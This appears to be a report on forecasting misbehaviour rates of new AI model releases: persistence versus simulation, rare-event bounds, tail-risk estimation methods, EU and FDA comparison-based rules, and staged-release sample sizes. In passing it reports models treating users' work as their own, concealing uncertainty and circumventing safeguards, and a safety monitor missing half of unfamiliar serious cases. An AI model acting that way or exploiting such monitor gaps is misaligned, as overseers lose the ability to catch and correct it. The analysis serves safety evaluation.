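There is a good case for keeping the last rate as the default until simulation has been shown to predict better. The last rate takes almost no extra work, because the developer has already counted the cases, and anyone with the counts can check it. It is also hard to manipulate once the developer has fixed the grader and the dates, since the old model's behaviour is already on record. A simulation requires many more choices, such as which conversations to replay and how to imitate the tools, and a company under pressure to release could keep adjusting them until the results looked good. Despite the extra work, simulation has not predicted rates better on average.

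That argument is stronger for choosing a forecast than for deciding whether to release a model. Persistence never predicts that a new model will be worse than the last one, so a company that wants to release has an obvious reason to prefer that forecast.

Even a perfectly accurate persistence forecast is also no reason to accept the rate it predicts. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed sexual content involving minors at a rate of 7.2 per 100,000 turns, before other safeguards took effect. At the same rate, the next model would produce 7,200 such replies in 100 million turns.

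A developer therefore needs less evidence to start an investigation than to remove a safeguard. A simulated rise should be enough to start an investigation, which can take little time. At 25.1 per 100,000, a simulation of 200,000 turns contains about 50 hateful replies, which one person can read in an afternoon. A developer should not remove a safeguard because of a simulated fall until real use confirms it. If the simulation shows nothing unusual, the last rate is a reasonable default estimate, provided that the old rate was acceptable and the behaviour is of a suitable kind.

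### Which behaviours suit the last rate?

The last rate works best for misbehaviour that is common and stable, such as concealed uncertainty, whose rate hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For such behaviour, a developer should need strong evidence before using a different estimate. But similar rates in one pair of releases are weak evidence of stability, so the developer should check several pairs.

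If the developer has retrained the model to reduce a common behaviour, the last rate shows what to expect if the training had no effect, so it is a useful baseline but a poor forecast. The developer should also check for side effects on related behaviour. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to undo its own changes to code without touching the user's work, and GPT-5.5 did this much better than GPT-5.4 in difficult tests. But when OpenAI simulated coding work inside the company, it found that GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own. The last rate would not have predicted this increase, and the targeted tests suggested an improvement.

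A new behaviour has no rate from the last release, and assuming a rate of zero would be a mistake because nobody has counted the behaviour. An audit of simulated replies can find only behaviour that old conversations provoke, and even an audit of real conversations can miss rare behaviour. A new type of misbehaviour just below the detection limit of 2.9 per 100,000 turns in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 audit would produce almost 2,900 cases in 100 million turns.

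### Behaviour too rare to count

Finding no cases of a rare failure is weak evidence that it won't happen. If the failure's true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np). This falls to 5 per cent when Np is about 3, so after zero cases in N trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three.

In OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulation, neither model reached the highest severity level in 54,218 coding tasks. The upper limit on the rate is therefore about 55 cases per million tasks. If the old model also had zero cases in a sample of that size, persistence and simulation would agree, but both would be compatible with dozens of serious incidents per million tasks.

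The limit also holds only if the monitor catches every case. OpenAI tested the monitor it used for GPT-5.5 by removing the relevant category from its instructions, to imitate an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. The monitor still gave 95 per cent of level-3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3, the main threshold for human review. If a monitor misses half the cases, the upper limit doubles.

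Larger samples help only up to a point. A developer would need about 30 million replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Two methods are designed to get more information from fewer replies.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful reply, even if that probability is tiny. They study how the highest probability grows as they include more prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10^(−1.8), or 1 in 60. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

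When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a danger is remote or likely, but it is far less precise than forecasts for common misbehaviour. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The method also assumes that people will send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test.

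Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make harmful replies easier to find by altering the model's internal activity so that it produces them more often. They then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a case. With k replies x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

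(1/k) × Σ [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] h(x_i),

where p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to a reply, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not.

Angell and colleagues' method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, in which ordinary sampling would usually find no cases. They also showed that a single reply can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but to 74 per cent at least once when asked each one 10,000 times.

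The method needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has but most outsiders don't. The tests used small models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. Neither team tested its forecasts against real use of a released model. For now, both methods are better for deciding which rare dangers need safeguards than for estimating a rate to publish.

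### Rules that already rely on the previous model

The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows a company to do less testing if a new model is similar enough to an earlier one. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

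The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), covers large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. For each risk, a new model may count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
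- The company knows of no other difference, for example in the model's design, tendencies or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty. A model that qualifies doesn't need to be tested for that risk by independent outside evaluators. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company may not have to publish a summary of its safety report either.

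This is stricter than persistence, because the company has to examine the new model. A much more capable model would usually fail the second condition. The rule is weaker on the reference model, which normally needs to have passed a full risk assessment but can qualify without one if it was already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025. The company must still know that model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

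US regulators have relied on similar comparisons for medical devices since 1976. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010). If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is at least as safe and effective and raises no new safety questions. Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* reports that about 98 per cent of devices that need review before sale take this route, and defends it as right for most devices.

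The main criticism is that showing a new device is equivalent to an unsafe one doesn't show that it is safe. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011), an expert committee found that the process generally didn't require evidence of safety or effectiveness. The committee wanted a new system combining review before sale with better monitoring afterwards (*FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process*, Medical Xpress, 2011).

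A long chain of comparisons can rest on very little evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018) found no clinical data in the public records for any of eleven meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, meaning later devices whose clearance traced back to them. One of the eleven had been on sale since before the 1976 law and had 183 descendants. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023) cites an estimate that about 4.3 per cent of devices rely on a predicate that its manufacturer had recalled.

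The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which runs the process, responds in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* that it reviews extensive safety and performance data. It adds that manufacturers recall fewer than 2 per cent of these devices each year for problems in its two more serious recall classes. The FDA has also barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, most of them since 2012.

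Recall figures don't settle the argument. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that 97 per cent of recalled devices had come through 510(k), about what one would expect if 98 per cent of all devices take this route. Devices that had gone through full approval, which requires independent evidence of safety, were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time. This doesn't show that comparison is the safer method, because the FDA reserves full approval for the riskiest devices.

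AI developers face the same problem when they choose a reference model. GPT-5.4's hate rate is close to GPT-5.1's, but it is more than twice GPT-5.2's and more than three times GPT-5's. Small increases can also add up. If a rate rises by 10 per cent with each release, no single increase will be detectable in a sample of 200,000 turns, but the rate will more than double within eight releases. A developer that uses the last rate as its default should therefore also set a limit that stays the same from one release to the next.

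### How soon real use replaces the forecast

A staged release gives the new model to a small, random share of users while the rest keep the old one. Because both groups use the product at the same time, news and seasons affect them equally. The number of turns needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. For a doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000, this gives about 235,000 turns per model, with around 24 cases from the old model and 47 from the new one.

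Suppose a product handles 100 million turns in three weeks, or about 4.8 million a day, and the new model gets 5 per cent of them.

| Old rate per 100,000 turns | Turns per model needed to detect a doubling | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23,500 | 2 to 3 hours |
| 10 | 235,000 | 1 day |
| 1 | 2.35 million | 10 days |
| 0.01 | 235 million | 2.7 years |

For common misbehaviour, a developer could replace either forecast with real data after a day of partial release. In that day, a rate of 20 per 100,000 would produce about 24 more harmful replies than the old rate. At full release, the same rate would produce about 480 more each day.

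These are minimum times. A developer that tracks twenty categories and wants only a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm needs about 450,000 turns per model instead of 235,000. It needs even more if a few users account for many of the cases, because their turns are not independent. People may also take weeks to discover what a new model will do.

Developers still need forecasts when they release a model in stages. They have to decide whether it is safe enough for the first 5 per cent of users, and for severe harms even one case may be too many. A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them if the rate turns out to be high. For very rare failures, even a full release may take weeks or months to produce enough data.

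Limited use can still reveal serious problems that no forecast covered, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model. In July 2026 OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. OpenAI didn't give the number of tasks, so outsiders can't use the rule of three to work out how reassuring that is.

### What to publish

Before release, a developer should publish the last measured rate and the simulated rate for each category, with the counts, dates and grader behind them. It should also say how it will score the two forecasts against each other, and at what rate it would add a safeguard or stop the release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gave simulated rates for the new model and compared simulated with real data for GPT-5.4, but its section on those forecasts included no scoring rule and no date for reporting the outcome.

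A complete entry for GPT-5.4 on hate would have listed the last rate (17.9 per 100,000), the simulated rate (25.1 per 100,000) and a limit, such as 30. A few weeks after release, the developer would have added the real rate of 39.0 and a score for each prediction.

The developer should measure that outcome before filters or other safeguards remove any replies. Otherwise, a correct warning that led to a successful filter would look like a false alarm.
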